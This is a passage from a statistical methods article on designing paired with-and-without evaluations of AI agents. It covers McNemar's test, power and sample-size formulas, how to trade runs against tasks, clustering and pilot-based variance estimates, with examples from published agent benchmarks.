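They recommend mid-p and advise against the exact test in any situation. The exact test's one advantage is that it guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, and it remains common in agent studies. For a safety assessment, the lost power seems to matter more than that guarantee, because it makes a dangerous uplift easier to miss. The exact test also can't give a significant result with fewer than six discordant pairs, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 2/32 = 0.0625.

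The versions can lead to different conclusions in large studies too. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two small open-weight models on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Gemma-7B correctly answered 295 questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong, and Llama-3-8B correctly answered 249 that Gemma-7B got wrong, a gap of 0.46 percentage points. The p-value was 0.049 with the bell-curve and mid-p versions and 0.054 with the exact one. The evidence is nearly the same in each case, so an investigator should choose the version before seeing the results.

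### How many tasks a paired study needs

Connor's formula, from 1987, gives the number of pairs for a planned study. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* writes it in terms of the discordant share d, which is the proportion of pairs that disagree, and the true uplift δ. For 5% significance and 80% power,

number of tasks = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The formula has two square roots because the variance of the paired difference is d if the aid has no effect and d − δ² if the uplift is δ. The table shows the results for a 10-point uplift. Its fourth column gives the corresponding correlation between results on the same task when the success rates are 40% and 50%.

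| Discordant share | Passed only with | Passed only without | Correlation | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 12% | 2% | 0.73 | 108 |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 0.61 | 155 |
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 234 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 | 391 |

The 100-task study has a discordant share of 30%, so it would need 234 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. A study with a smaller discordant share needs fewer tasks to detect the same gain, because fewer losses offset the gains. At a share of 14%, it would need 108 tasks. Those would yield only about 15 discordant pairs, however, so an investigator who plans to use the exact test should add some more tasks.

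Guessing the discordant share in advance is the hard part. Stata's planning command, *power pairedproportions*, accepts either the two discordant proportions or the two success rates and a correlation. Neither set of inputs can be worked out from the success rates alone, so a small pilot study is the natural source. According to the documentation for SAS, another statistics package, Connor's formula tends to slightly overestimate the number of pairs needed, but this error is small compared with the difference between the rows of the table.

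### What pairing saves

Kotawala measured the benefit of pairing using real question-by-question scores for five open-weight models on four tests, which gave 40 comparisons. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions would be needed to detect the observed gap with a paired test and with the formula for unpaired scores. The unpaired formula required more questions in every case, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39, with a median of 2.15.

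Pairing reduces the required sample size by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two results on the same task. In the 100-task study, ρ is 0.41, so the factor is about 1.7. Wang's rule for paired differences implies a correlation of 0.5 and a factor of 2, close to Kotawala's median.

Multiplying the answer from a sample-size calculator for unpaired proportions by 1 − ρ can give about half the number of tasks needed. This happens when the calculator's formula includes the variance of only one condition. For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.30, the right answer is 1,028 tasks. Such a calculator gives 736, which the multiplication reduces to 515, and a study of that size would have about 51% power instead of 80%. A calculator that includes the variance of both conditions gives 1,471 tasks per condition, and the same multiplication gives 1,030,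 which is almost exactly right. Entering 65% and 60% is therefore a quick way to check which formula a calculator uses. Kotawala found the mistake easy to make with common tools but did not establish how often it occurs in published evaluations.

### Luck among the discordant pairs

In medicine, a discordant pair often means that something about the patient changed. With agents, many discordant pairs are only luck. Suppose the agent passes a task with probability p under both conditions. Two runs disagree if the first passes and the second fails, or the reverse, so the probability of disagreement is

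p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

That is 50% for a task with a pass probability of 0.5, 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99.

*ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate web interfaces, ran GPT-5 mini twice on the same 278 tasks under the same condition. The model passed 52.5% of the tasks in each run, but the result changed on 48 tasks (17.3%), with 24 changes in each direction. If the second run had included a useless set of instructions, an investigator might have credited them with solving 24 new tasks.

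If every task had a pass probability of 52.5%, half the tasks would have changed result. The share was much lower because pass probabilities tend to cluster near 0 and 100%, as Wang found. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It passed 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time. If we treat the results on those 105 tasks as certain and assume the agent passes each of the other 45 half the time, two single runs would disagree on 15% of the 150 tasks. If every task instead had a pass probability of 68%, the agent's overall success rate, the two runs would disagree on 44%.

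When the aid does have an effect, the discordant share has four parts:

discordant share = σ²(with) + σ²(without) + ω² + uplift²

The first three terms are the variance of the paired difference with one run per condition, and the last is the square of the average uplift. With the values assumed for the 100-task study, the terms sum to 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.30, the discordant share in the table. If the instructions had no effect and the run variances stayed the same, 24 of the 100 tasks would still be discordant. In the steady set from the previous section, where the instructions help equally on every task, run-to-run variance accounts for 48 of every 49 discordant pairs.

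On a rerun, many of the 30 tasks on which the conditions disagreed would favor the other condition or have the same result in both, so the study doesn't show that the instructions fixed 20 tasks and broke 10. McNemar's test is still valid because luck is equally likely to favor either condition, but the disagreements that luck adds make a real uplift harder to detect.

*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, ran each configuration once per bug in its main experiment. The researchers warn that McNemar's test treats these outcomes as fixed and does not quantify how much a rerun would differ, so they repeated both conditions twice with one of their two models. Single runs do leave that difference unknown, but the p-value partly accounts for chance, because chance disagreements increase b + c and so reduce z.

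### Why repeated runs are not extra pairs

McNemar's test needs one result per task under each condition, but repeated runs produce several. Pairing the runs by number, so that run 1 with the aid is matched to run 1 without it, would be arbitrary. Each run starts fresh, so the first run with the aid is no more closely related to the first run without it than to the third.

The numbering of the runs can still change the result, even when the number of passes in each condition stays the same. Suppose an agent attempts a task three times with the aid and three times without it, passing the first two aided runs and only one unaided run. If the unaided pass came first, pairing the runs by number gives one pair that favors the aid and none against it. If it came last, there are two pairs in favor and one against. Ten tasks with this pattern would split 10–0 in the first case (exact p = 0.002) and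 20–10 in the second (exact p = 0.099).

Run pairs also cannot count as separate tasks, for the same reason that Zhou and colleagues' 495 runs could not count as 495 problems. In the uneven set, treating ten runs on each of 100 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks gives a standard error of 1.8 points, but the true standard error for new tasks is 4.5 points.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when one patient contributes several answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers to several questions with those of their relatives. Its authors point out that the answers within a patient–relative pair are not independent, and that the ordinary test could understate the standard error. They used a correction by Durkalski and colleagues, which first averages within each pair. For an agent study, let D be the share of runs passed on a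 task with the aid minus the share passed without it. With equal numbers of runs, the corrected statistic is

z² = (sum of D)² / (sum of D²)

D doesn't depend on the numbering of the runs. For the task above, D is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 under either numbering. With one run per condition, D is 1, −1 or 0, and the formula becomes McNemar's (b − c)²/(b + c).

Some recent agent studies make the same distinction. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), on agents' long-term memory, uses the exact McNemar test for paired pass-or-fail outcomes. When the baseline has five runs per case, it first averages the runs of each case. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a memory benchmark, groups runs by test case in its main analysis and reports McNemar's test on pooled runs only as a secondary check.

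The same caution applies when several agents attempt the same tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on what they may do, runs a separate McNemar test for each of ten models and treats the results pooled over models as descriptive only. The bug-fixing study instead adds up the results of all its agents on each bug, then counts the bugs on which each condition did better.

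### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test does not rely on a normal distribution. The investigator calculates the average of the task differences D, then reassigns the labels "with" and "without" many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of relabelings that produce an average at least as large as the observed one.

The investigator can relabel the results in two ways, which test different claims. The first is to shuffle individual runs between the two conditions within each task. If the agent passes one run of three without the aid and all three with it, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. Four of them reproduce the observed difference of +2/3, twelve give no difference and four give −2/3. Combining these shuffles across all tasks tests whether the aid made any difference on these particular tasks.

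Alternatively, the investigator can swap all the runs of a task together, which only reverses the sign of D. The test then accounts for how much the effect varies across tasks, as a claim about new tasks requires. In the uneven set with ten runs per task, the chance variation in the uplift is about 1.5 points when runs are shuffled and about 4.6 points when whole tasks are swapped. The 10-point uplift would usually be significant under both tests, but a 5-point uplift on an equally uneven set would often be significant only when runs are shuffled.

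If tasks resemble each other, a permutation test has to swap the conditions for the whole group together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that configure software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families with shared files and structure. Its permutation test reverses the sign of all the differences in a family at once, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all. For Gemini 3.6 Flash against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 combinations gave a gap at least as large as the observed one, a p-value of 0.0015. Against Claude Sonnet 5, 9,728 did, a p-value of 0.59. Kotawala found that some gaps between models that had seemed clear were unresolved after accounting for such groups.

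In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave a web automation agent 43 vaguely worded tasks in Google Slides, such as "add a Q&A slide at the end". In one condition, the agent had only the task description. In others, it also had a recorded demonstration, either as a flat list of actions or as actions grouped under labeled subgoals. The agent attempted each task three times per condition, and the researchers counted a task as passed if the agent succeeded at least twice.

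By this majority vote, the agent passed 33 tasks with no demonstration and 39 with the grouped one. The two conditions disagreed on six tasks, and the agent passed all six only with the demonstration, so the exact McNemar p-value is 2/2⁶ = 0.031. Shuffling the condition labels within each task, using all 129 runs per condition, gave a p-value of 0.034. With the flat list, the agent gained six tasks and lost two compared with no demonstration, for a McNemar p-value of 74/256 = 0.289.

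This is reasonable evidence that grouped demonstrations helped, although with one fewer win the split would have been 5–0 and the p-value 0.0625. The evidence that grouping beats a flat list is much weaker. A significant gain for one format and a nonsignificant gain for the other do not show that the formats differ. In the direct comparison over all 85 tasks, grouping without extra annotations won three discordant tasks and lost one (exact p = 0.625).

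Majority voting makes McNemar's test usable again, but it changes the quantity being measured. An agent that passes 40% of single runs passes at least two of three runs 35% of the time, and one that passes 60% does so 65% of the time. A true uplift of 20 percentage points therefore appears as 30. The vote also discards the difference between two passes and three. Averaging the runs avoids both problems.

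### When the task set is small

Uplift is commonly reported as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies the bell-curve approximation when samples are large. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated thousands of benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and known true accuracies, then checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For a single model on 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. In paired comparisons with few questions, the standard intervals and those from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, also contained the true value much less often than their nominal rate.

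The approximation fails most visibly at the extremes. If an agent gets the same result under both conditions on each of 20 tasks, every paired difference is zero, and so is the estimated standard error. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, as if the study had proved that the aid has no effect.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for comparisons. The method starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the two success rates and their correlation, and updates it with the results. The interval keeps a sensible width even when all pairs agree. In the main simulations, the prior matched the process that generated the data, which favors the Bayesian method. When the two did not match, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

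Their warning applies less to McNemar's test. In the scenarios Fagerland and colleagues examined, the false positive rate of even the bell-curve version never exceeded 5.37%, with as few as ten pairs. One reason is that the test calculates its standard error assuming no effect, while the usual interval estimates it from a lopsided sample. For the 6–0 split in the demonstration study, the interval around the 14-point gain runs from about 4 to 24 points and corresponds to a p-value of 0.009. McNemar's test gives 0.014 with the bell curve, 0.016 with mid-p and 0.031 with the exact version. The choice of test matters little by 500 pairs. In Kotawala's simulations at that size, five tests had false positive rates within 1.1 points of 5%, and the exact test had about 3 points less power than mid-p.

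For a small study with one run per task, a mid-p test and a Bayesian interval complement each other, because the test measures the evidence for an effect and the interval shows how large the effect could be. With several runs per task, the permutation test is the simplest option, but if it swaps the condition labels of whole tasks, the number of tasks limits how small the p-value can be. Five tasks have only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 2/32 = 0.0625, even if the agent runs each task a thousand times.

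## How many tasks and how many runs per task

An investigator planning a study has to choose how many tasks to use and how many times to run each one. Miller gives a formula that links both numbers to the smallest uplift the study can reliably detect.

### From the standard error to the number of tasks

As before, the minimum detectable effect δ is z₁ + z₂ standard errors, with z₁ = 1.96 for the 5% significance level and z₂ = 0.84 for 80% power. Substituting the standard error for n tasks and K runs per condition gives

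δ = (z₁ + z₂) × √((ω² + σ²(with)/K + σ²(without)/K) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²(with)/K + σ²(without)/K) / δ²

With these conventions, (z₁ + z₂)² is 7.85. Because δ is squared, detecting half the uplift takes four times as many tasks. The 100-task study had a task-effect variance of 0.05 and a run variance of 0.12 in each condition. Detecting an uplift of 10 points with one run per task would therefore take 7.85 × (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.12)/0.01 = 228 tasks. Connor's formula gave 234, because it calculates the cutoff using the slightly larger variance that applies when the aid has no effect.

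Miller's example is a test with 198 questions, a run variance of 1/6 for each model and a task-effect variance of 1/9. Going from one run per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (The formula gives 13.27 and 7.57, so Miller seems to have cut off the last digit.) The task-effect variance should be 1/12, however, not 1/9. Miller assumes that pass probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100% for both models, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each model's pass probabilities therefore have a variance of 1/12 and their covariance is 1/24, so the task-effect variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. With this value, the minimum detectable effects are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The same error affects Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, which comes from a calculation for a 3-point difference without run noise. That calculation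 gives 969 questions with 1/9 and 727 with 1/12.

### More runs or more tasks

Suppose the 100-task study used a less consistent agent, with a run variance of 1/6 in each condition, and the task-effect variance were 0.04, so that the true uplift had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks. The table compares repeating the original 100 tasks with running more tasks once per condition, for the same total number of runs.

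| Total runs | Runs per task on 100 tasks | Minimum detectable effect | Tasks if each is run once | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 17.1 points | 100 | 17.1 points |
| 600 | 3 | 10.9 points | 300 | 9.9 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9.1 points | 500 | 7.7 points |
| 2,000 | 10 | 7.6 points | 1,000 | 5.4 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.6 points | Unlimited | 0 |

With 100 tasks, going from one run per task to three lowers the minimum detectable effect by 6.2 points, but going from three to ten lowers it by only another 3.3. No number of runs on 100 tasks can bring it below 5.6 points, but a single run on each of 1,000 tasks can.

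For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are always at least as good as repeats, because adding tasks averages out both the variation between tasks and the variation between runs of the same task. Repeats make sense when new tasks are hard to create or find, or when the conclusion concerns only the tasks in the study.

### The cheapest number of runs

Let c_task be the cost of writing, checking and setting up one more task, and c_run the cost of one run. With K runs under each condition, a task costs c_task + 2K·c_run in total. If the run variance is σ² in both conditions, the number of tasks needed is proportional to ω² + 2σ²/K, so the total cost is proportional to

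(ω² + 2σ²/K) × (c_task + 2K·c_run)

Multiplying this out gives two terms that don't depend on K and two that do:

2ω²·c_run·K + 2σ²·c_task/K

As K increases, the left term rises and the right term falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √(2σ²·c_task / (2ω²·c_run))

The 2 in the numerator, from adding two run variances, cancels the 2 in the denominator, from paying for two runs. More runs per task are worthwhile when the agent is inconsistent or tasks are expensive, and fewer when the uplift varies a lot between tasks or runs are expensive.

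Suppose a task costs $200 to prepare and a run costs $2. With the variances above, the best K is about 20. The next table gives the cost of a study that can detect 10 points.

| Runs per task and condition | Tasks needed | Cost at $200 per new task | Cost if the tasks already exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 294 | $59,976 | $1,176 |
| 5 | 84 | $18,480 | $1,680 |
| 10 | 58 | $13,920 | $2,320 |
| 20 | 45 | $12,600 | $3,600 |
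| 50 | 37 | $14,800 | $7,400 |

A rough guess at the variances is enough for choosing K, the number of runs per task, because the study's total cost changes little near the best value. A study with 10 runs per task costs only about 10% more than one with 20, but a study with a single run per task costs almost five times as much. If the tasks already exist, as in a large public benchmark, one run per task is cheapest.

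The best number of runs per task depends on the price of a run, which varies widely between agents. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 agent configurations predict the results of laboratory experiments, and the average cost of a scored run ranged from $0.22 to $65.91 across configurations. If a new task cost $500 and the variances were the same as in the example, the best number of runs per task would be about 97 at the lowest price and 6 at the highest.

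In the steady set from the earlier comparison, the instructions help equally on every task, so ω² is zero and the formula puts no limit on K. A few tasks run many times would measure the uplift as well as many tasks run a few times. In the uneven set, the best K at $200 per task and $2 per run is only 6. Investigators rarely know in advance which case applies and can't find out from a handful of tasks, so it is risky to use few tasks just because they expect the uplift to be even.

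*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers the case where the budget can't cover every planned run, using an example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. The investigator can run a random subset of the tasks more often and skip the rest, and the confidence interval then accounts for both the skipped tasks and the missing runs. The interval is for the score that all 4,400 planned runs would have given, so it doesn't cover tasks outside the 880.

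The share of tasks a study can skip depends on the benchmark, so investigators can't take a safe percentage from one benchmark and apply it to another. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed public results to find the smallest share of tasks that would usually lead to the same decisions as the full set, while leaving no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for tau-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left 27% of the comparisons undecided, but 35% of the tasks were enough when the threshold for a decision rose from zero to 10 points.

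### Required runs when the tasks are fixed

Bjarnason and colleagues provide a table of required runs that looks far less demanding. At the median standard deviation of their ten repeated rounds, 1.5 points, they find that each agent needs 9 runs of the benchmark to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Their formula is

runs per agent = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation between rounds. The 2 is there because both agents' scores vary.

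The formula above is Miller's formula with the task-effect variance ω² set to zero and n = 500, solved for K. A round averages 500 tasks, so s² is σ²/500. The 9 runs are therefore enough for a claim about those 500 issues, but for a claim about software issues in general, the variance must also include ω²/500. The next table assumes ω² = 0.02, so the true uplift has a standard deviation of 14 points across tasks.

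| Runs per task and condition | Minimum detectable effect on those 500 tasks | Minimum detectable effect for tasks of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 9 | 2.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 36 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 points |

With one run per task, it hardly matters whether the minimum detectable effect is calculated for these 500 tasks or for tasks of that kind in general. With 36 runs per task, the minimum detectable effect for tasks in general is twice the published figure. A study limited to these 500 tasks could not reliably detect a 1-point uplift for tasks of that kind, however many times it ran each one. It would need about 2,060 tasks with 36 runs each.

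The ω² of 0.02 is an assumption, because the study didn't test an aid. Wang's result for two closely related versions of a model on this benchmark would put ω² near 0.006, and 9 runs would then detect a difference of 2.2 points.

The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the agent. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 runs at the lowest standard deviation in the study (0.7 points) and 13 at the highest (1.8 points). Stricter statistical standards also require more runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the number rises from 9 to 14 at a 1% significance level, or to 15 for 95% power at the usual 5% level.

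### Related tasks

In Miller's formula, n is the number of independent tasks, but benchmark tasks often come in clusters, such as several bug reports from one software project or several questions about one passage. If instructions help with one bug in a project, they probably help with others there, so ten bugs from one project provide less information than ten bugs from ten projects.

The intra-cluster correlation measures how similar the paired differences are within a cluster. With m tasks per cluster, the variance of the average uplift increases by a factor called the design effect:

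design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The factor ranges from 1 when the correlation is zero, where the clusters can be ignored, to m when the correlation is 1, where each cluster provides only as much information as one task. The required number of tasks is multiplied by the same factor.

Miller measured the effect of clustering with Anthropic models on three tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages raised its standard error about threefold, from 0.44 to 1.34, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. The standard error rose by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics problem in several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for a single model's score. In a paired comparison, some of the similarity within a cluster cancels, because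 a difficult passage is difficult under both conditions.

Even with pairing, a large test can have too few questions to reliably separate closely ranked models. Kotawala compared neighboring models among the ten best on a public leaderboard, using MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. A pair counted as unresolved if detecting a gap of the observed size with 80% power would take more questions than the test has. Of the 9 pairs, 4 were unresolved when all questions were treated as independent, and 6 were unresolved when questions were clustered by subject.

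The median intra-cluster correlation was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even a small correlation can substantially increase the number of questions needed. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. The required number of questions rose from 432 to 13,621 because most of the gap came from a few subjects.

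The count also depends on what the investigator treats as a cluster. It was 4 with random clusters, 5 when Kotawala split each subject in half, and 9 when the clusters were four levels of difficulty. Clustering by difficulty is hard to justify because the clusters are defined using the ten models' results. Subjects are a more natural choice, but whether to correct for them depends on the claim. Differences between subjects are a source of chance variation if the conclusion is meant to extend to other subjects, but not if a repeat of the study would use the same 14.

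Clustering by project matters more as the number of runs per task grows, because extra runs average out the independent run noise but don't reduce the variance that tasks from the same project share. Suppose the 100 tasks in the example come from 20 projects with five tasks each, and half of the task-effect variance of 0.04 is shared within projects. Clustering then raises the minimum detectable effect from 17.1 to 18.9 points with one run per task, and from 7.6 to 11.0 points with ten. Even with unlimited runs, it would be 9.7 points. Adding projects would help more than adding tasks from the same 20 projects.

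### What has to be repeated

The unit of replication is whatever would have to be produced again to repeat the study, so a study can test an aid only a few times even if it contains thousands of runs. In a study of whether instructions written by a model help agents, each set of instructions is one example, however many tasks an agent attempts with it. More runs with the same set would give a more precise estimate of whether that set helps, but they wouldn't show whether another set written by the model would help.

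Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, studied whether models can improve the scaffold, or harness, they work in. Each model wrote a scaffold for playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the agent has to discover the rules, then revised it twice using records of play on five games. The researchers tested every version on those five games and 20 others. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each produced three lineages, each consisting of a scaffold and its two revisions. This gave 27 lineages, 81 scaffolds and 2,025 game evaluations.

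How precisely the study measures the benefit of revision depends on the number of lineages (27) rather than the number of evaluations (2,025). On the 20 other games, the average score rose by 2.8 points on a 0–100 scale between the first and last versions (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Lineages differed widely, even with the same model. Three lineages of GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same kinds of revision strategy, but their scores changed by +33.2, −15.2 and −10.7 points.

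The change had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across the 27 lineages, so the standard error was 11.9/√27 = 2.3 points and the minimum detectable effect was 6.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the approximation. Reaching 80% power would take 14 lineages for a true gain of 10 points, 47 for 5 points and 126 for 3 points.

Repeating the games might not lower the minimum detectable effect much. The researchers ran one finished scaffold ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. If every scaffold were that consistent, unlimited repeats would lower the minimum detectable effect only to about 5.9 points. If the standard deviation were 8 points, they would lower it to 2.1 points, so the conclusion depends heavily on the variation measured in one scaffold. Adding lineages also costs less than repeating the games. Evaluating every scaffold ten times instead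 of once would add about $145,000, whereas a study with 126 lineages would cost about $85,000 in total.

The average change was positive on 13 of the 20 games and negative on seven, ranging from +20.4 to −15.0 points. The interval accounts only for variation between lineages on these same games, so a claim about new games would need more games as well as more lineages.

Huang (2026) faced the same problem in *SPRING-5*, a study of automatic methods for rewriting the documentation of software tools. The benchmark has 344 tasks in only 20 tool families, and a method writes one description for each family. A misleading description can spoil every task in its family, so Huang resampled families instead of tasks to calculate confidence intervals. The main outcome was a cost ratio based on the number of tool calls, in which a wrong answer counted as using the full allowance. With 20 families, the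 study would detect a difference of 0.20 in this ratio 54% of the time and a difference of 0.10 only 19% of the time.

At the other extreme, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeated a single task 52 times for each of six combinations of agent and model. The agent had to improve the code of a program that predicts flight delays. The result was scored by its AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above one that was on time. With only three runs per combination, a comparison of two agents on the same model would have favored the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time.

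In another comparison, a larger model scored 0.0091 higher than a smaller one from the same family, which is 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 21 runs of each model. But when the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the lead shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, which by the same rule would take about 83 runs of each to detect. Repeating one task can give a very precise result for that task without showing whether the result holds for even a close variant.

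### Why the published numbers differ

The table puts the requirements of these studies side by side, all for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Study | One repetition | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Repetitions needed | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | One round of 500 tasks | 1.5 points | 2 points; 1 point | 9; 36 per agent | Those 500 tasks |
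| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | One run of one task | 0.0104 AUC | 0.0091; 0.0039 | 21; 113 per combination | That task |
| Huang | One tool family | 0.45 in cost ratio | 0.20; 0.10 | 39; 162 families | Other tools of that kind |
| Lehmann and Vahdati | One lineage | 11.9 points | 5 points; 3 points | 47; 126 lineages | Other lineages, same games |

Nearly the same rule produces all of these numbers. If each repetition gives a paired difference, the required number of repetitions is 7.85 × (standard deviation/difference)². If the two conditions are separate groups of runs, each group needs twice as many, which Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round to 16 × (standard deviation/difference)². For Huang's families, the rule gives 40 and 159, close to the simulated 39 and 162. For the lineages, it gives 45 and 124, and a correction for small samples raises these to 47 and 126.

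The studies' different repetition counts are therefore consistent. Nine rounds are enough in the first row because each round averages 500 tasks and the 2-point effect is more than one standard deviation. An investigator who reuses one of these numbers has to check that the new study has the same unit of replication and a similar ratio of effect to noise. Nine runs would be far too few for a study of one task with an effect of half a standard deviation, which needs about 63 runs under each condition.

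### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The formula needs values for ω² and σ² before the study starts. They can come from a pilot that runs both conditions on the same tasks, with at least two runs of each task per condition. If an agent passes k of K runs on a pass-or-fail task, the estimate of that task's run variance is

k(K − k) / (K(K − 1))

For a task with three passes in five runs, the estimated run-to-run variance is 3 × 2/(5 × 4) = 0.30. The average of these variances over all tasks in a condition estimates σ² for that condition. To estimate ω², the investigator calculates the difference in pass rate between conditions for each task, takes the variance of those differences across tasks, and applies Wang's correction for run noise.

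Miller's instructions leave out that correction and assume that the pilot has many runs per task. Without the correction, if the run variance is 1/6 in each condition and the pilot has two runs per task, a true ω² of 0.04 would appear as 0.21 on average. With five runs, it would appear as 0.107, and the calculated number of tasks needed to detect a 10-point difference would be 136 instead of 84, because the calculation would count the run noise twice. If tasks are clustered, Miller advises including whole clusters in the pilot, since a few tasks from each would not show how similar the tasks within a cluster are.

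Even a correctly computed estimate of ω² is imprecise. In a pilot with 20 tasks and five runs per task in each condition (200 runs in total), the estimate has a standard error of about 0.035 if the true value is 0.04 and the differences are roughly normally distributed. The estimate would be negative in about one such pilot in nine, because the measured uplift would vary less across tasks than run noise alone would predict. An investigator who took that result at face value would wrongly conclude that more runs can replace more tasks.

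The combined variance, ω² + (σ²(with) + σ²(without))/K, is easier to estimate because it is the variance of the observed task differences. If the main study uses the same K as the pilot, its components don't need to be estimated separately. The estimate is still imprecise with 20 pilot tasks. If it leads to a plan for 84 tasks, the 95% interval for the number needed runs from about 49 to 179. Multiplying the estimated variance by 1.39 avoids an underestimate in four pilots out of five and raises the plan to 117 tasks. With 100 pilot tasks, the typical error of the combined variance falls from 32% to 14%, but a pilot of that size is larger than many main studies.

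Plans based on whole-benchmark scores have the same problem. If ten rounds of one agent have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.0 to 2.7 points, so detecting a 2-point difference could take from 5 to 30 rounds.

Run noise in *Science Prediction Universe* differed widely between tasks. Tu and colleagues ran one agent five more times on 29 tasks, with scores that could range from −1 to 1. The standard deviation between runs of the same task was 0.150, with a 95% interval from 0.090 to 0.209. When run noise dominates, the number of tasks needed is proportional to its variance, so a study planned with the upper end of that interval would need more than five times as many tasks as one planned with the lower end. Four of the 29 tasks accounted for 71% of the variation between runs, and the standard deviation on the median task was 0.089. A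 pilot without those four tasks would have made the agent look much more consistent, and a plan based on the median task would allow for only about a third of the average run variance.

The standard deviation of average scores across tasks was 0.219, but this reflects differences in difficulty, not in uplift. The repeated runs covered only one condition, so they can't be used to estimate ω².

Reusing convenient data can also bias a pilot's estimate of noise. Huang first estimated noise from tool descriptions that no method had edited, since any change in their scores had to be chance. With the stronger of two models, only 11 of the 20 families ever went unedited, and none of their repeat comparisons looked like an improvement. When Huang instead compared repeated runs of all 20 original descriptions, 9.2% of the comparisons looked like improvements although nothing had changed. The methods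 tended to edit the descriptions that caused trouble, so the unedited ones were the least noisy.

The uplift used in the calculation should not come from the pilot. It is the least certain input and affects the required sample size most, since an estimate twice the true value makes the study four times too small. Choosing the most promising result makes this worse because the largest observed difference is usually partly luck. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that their own requirements are too low for this reason, and advise sizing a study on the smallest difference that would change a decision. The calculation works when its inputs are accurate. Kotawala used the true gap in each of three real model comparison datasets to calculate a sample size, then repeatedly drew samples of that size. The tests detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time.

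## Average gains and task-by-task gains in studies of agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can load while it works. The main file explains how to do one kind of task, and the folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. At the start of a run, the agent sees only each skill's name and a short description, and it opens the full text if it judges the skill relevant. One public directory listed more than 1.5 million skills in September 2026, and anyone can install one without evidence that it helps.

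Skills have become one of the most studied aids for agents, and they suit a with-and-without comparison because an investigator can add or remove the folder without changing anything else. The best-known study, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), paired 87 tasks from eight fields, such as finance and natural science, with expert-curated skills. It tested 18 configurations, each a model in a particular scaffold. Every configuration attempted every task three times with the skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points.

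On 13 tasks, however, the average pass rate fell. Li and colleagues read transcripts from these tasks and found that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, some replaced a better approach the agent would have taken on its own, and some committed the agent to software it could not debug.

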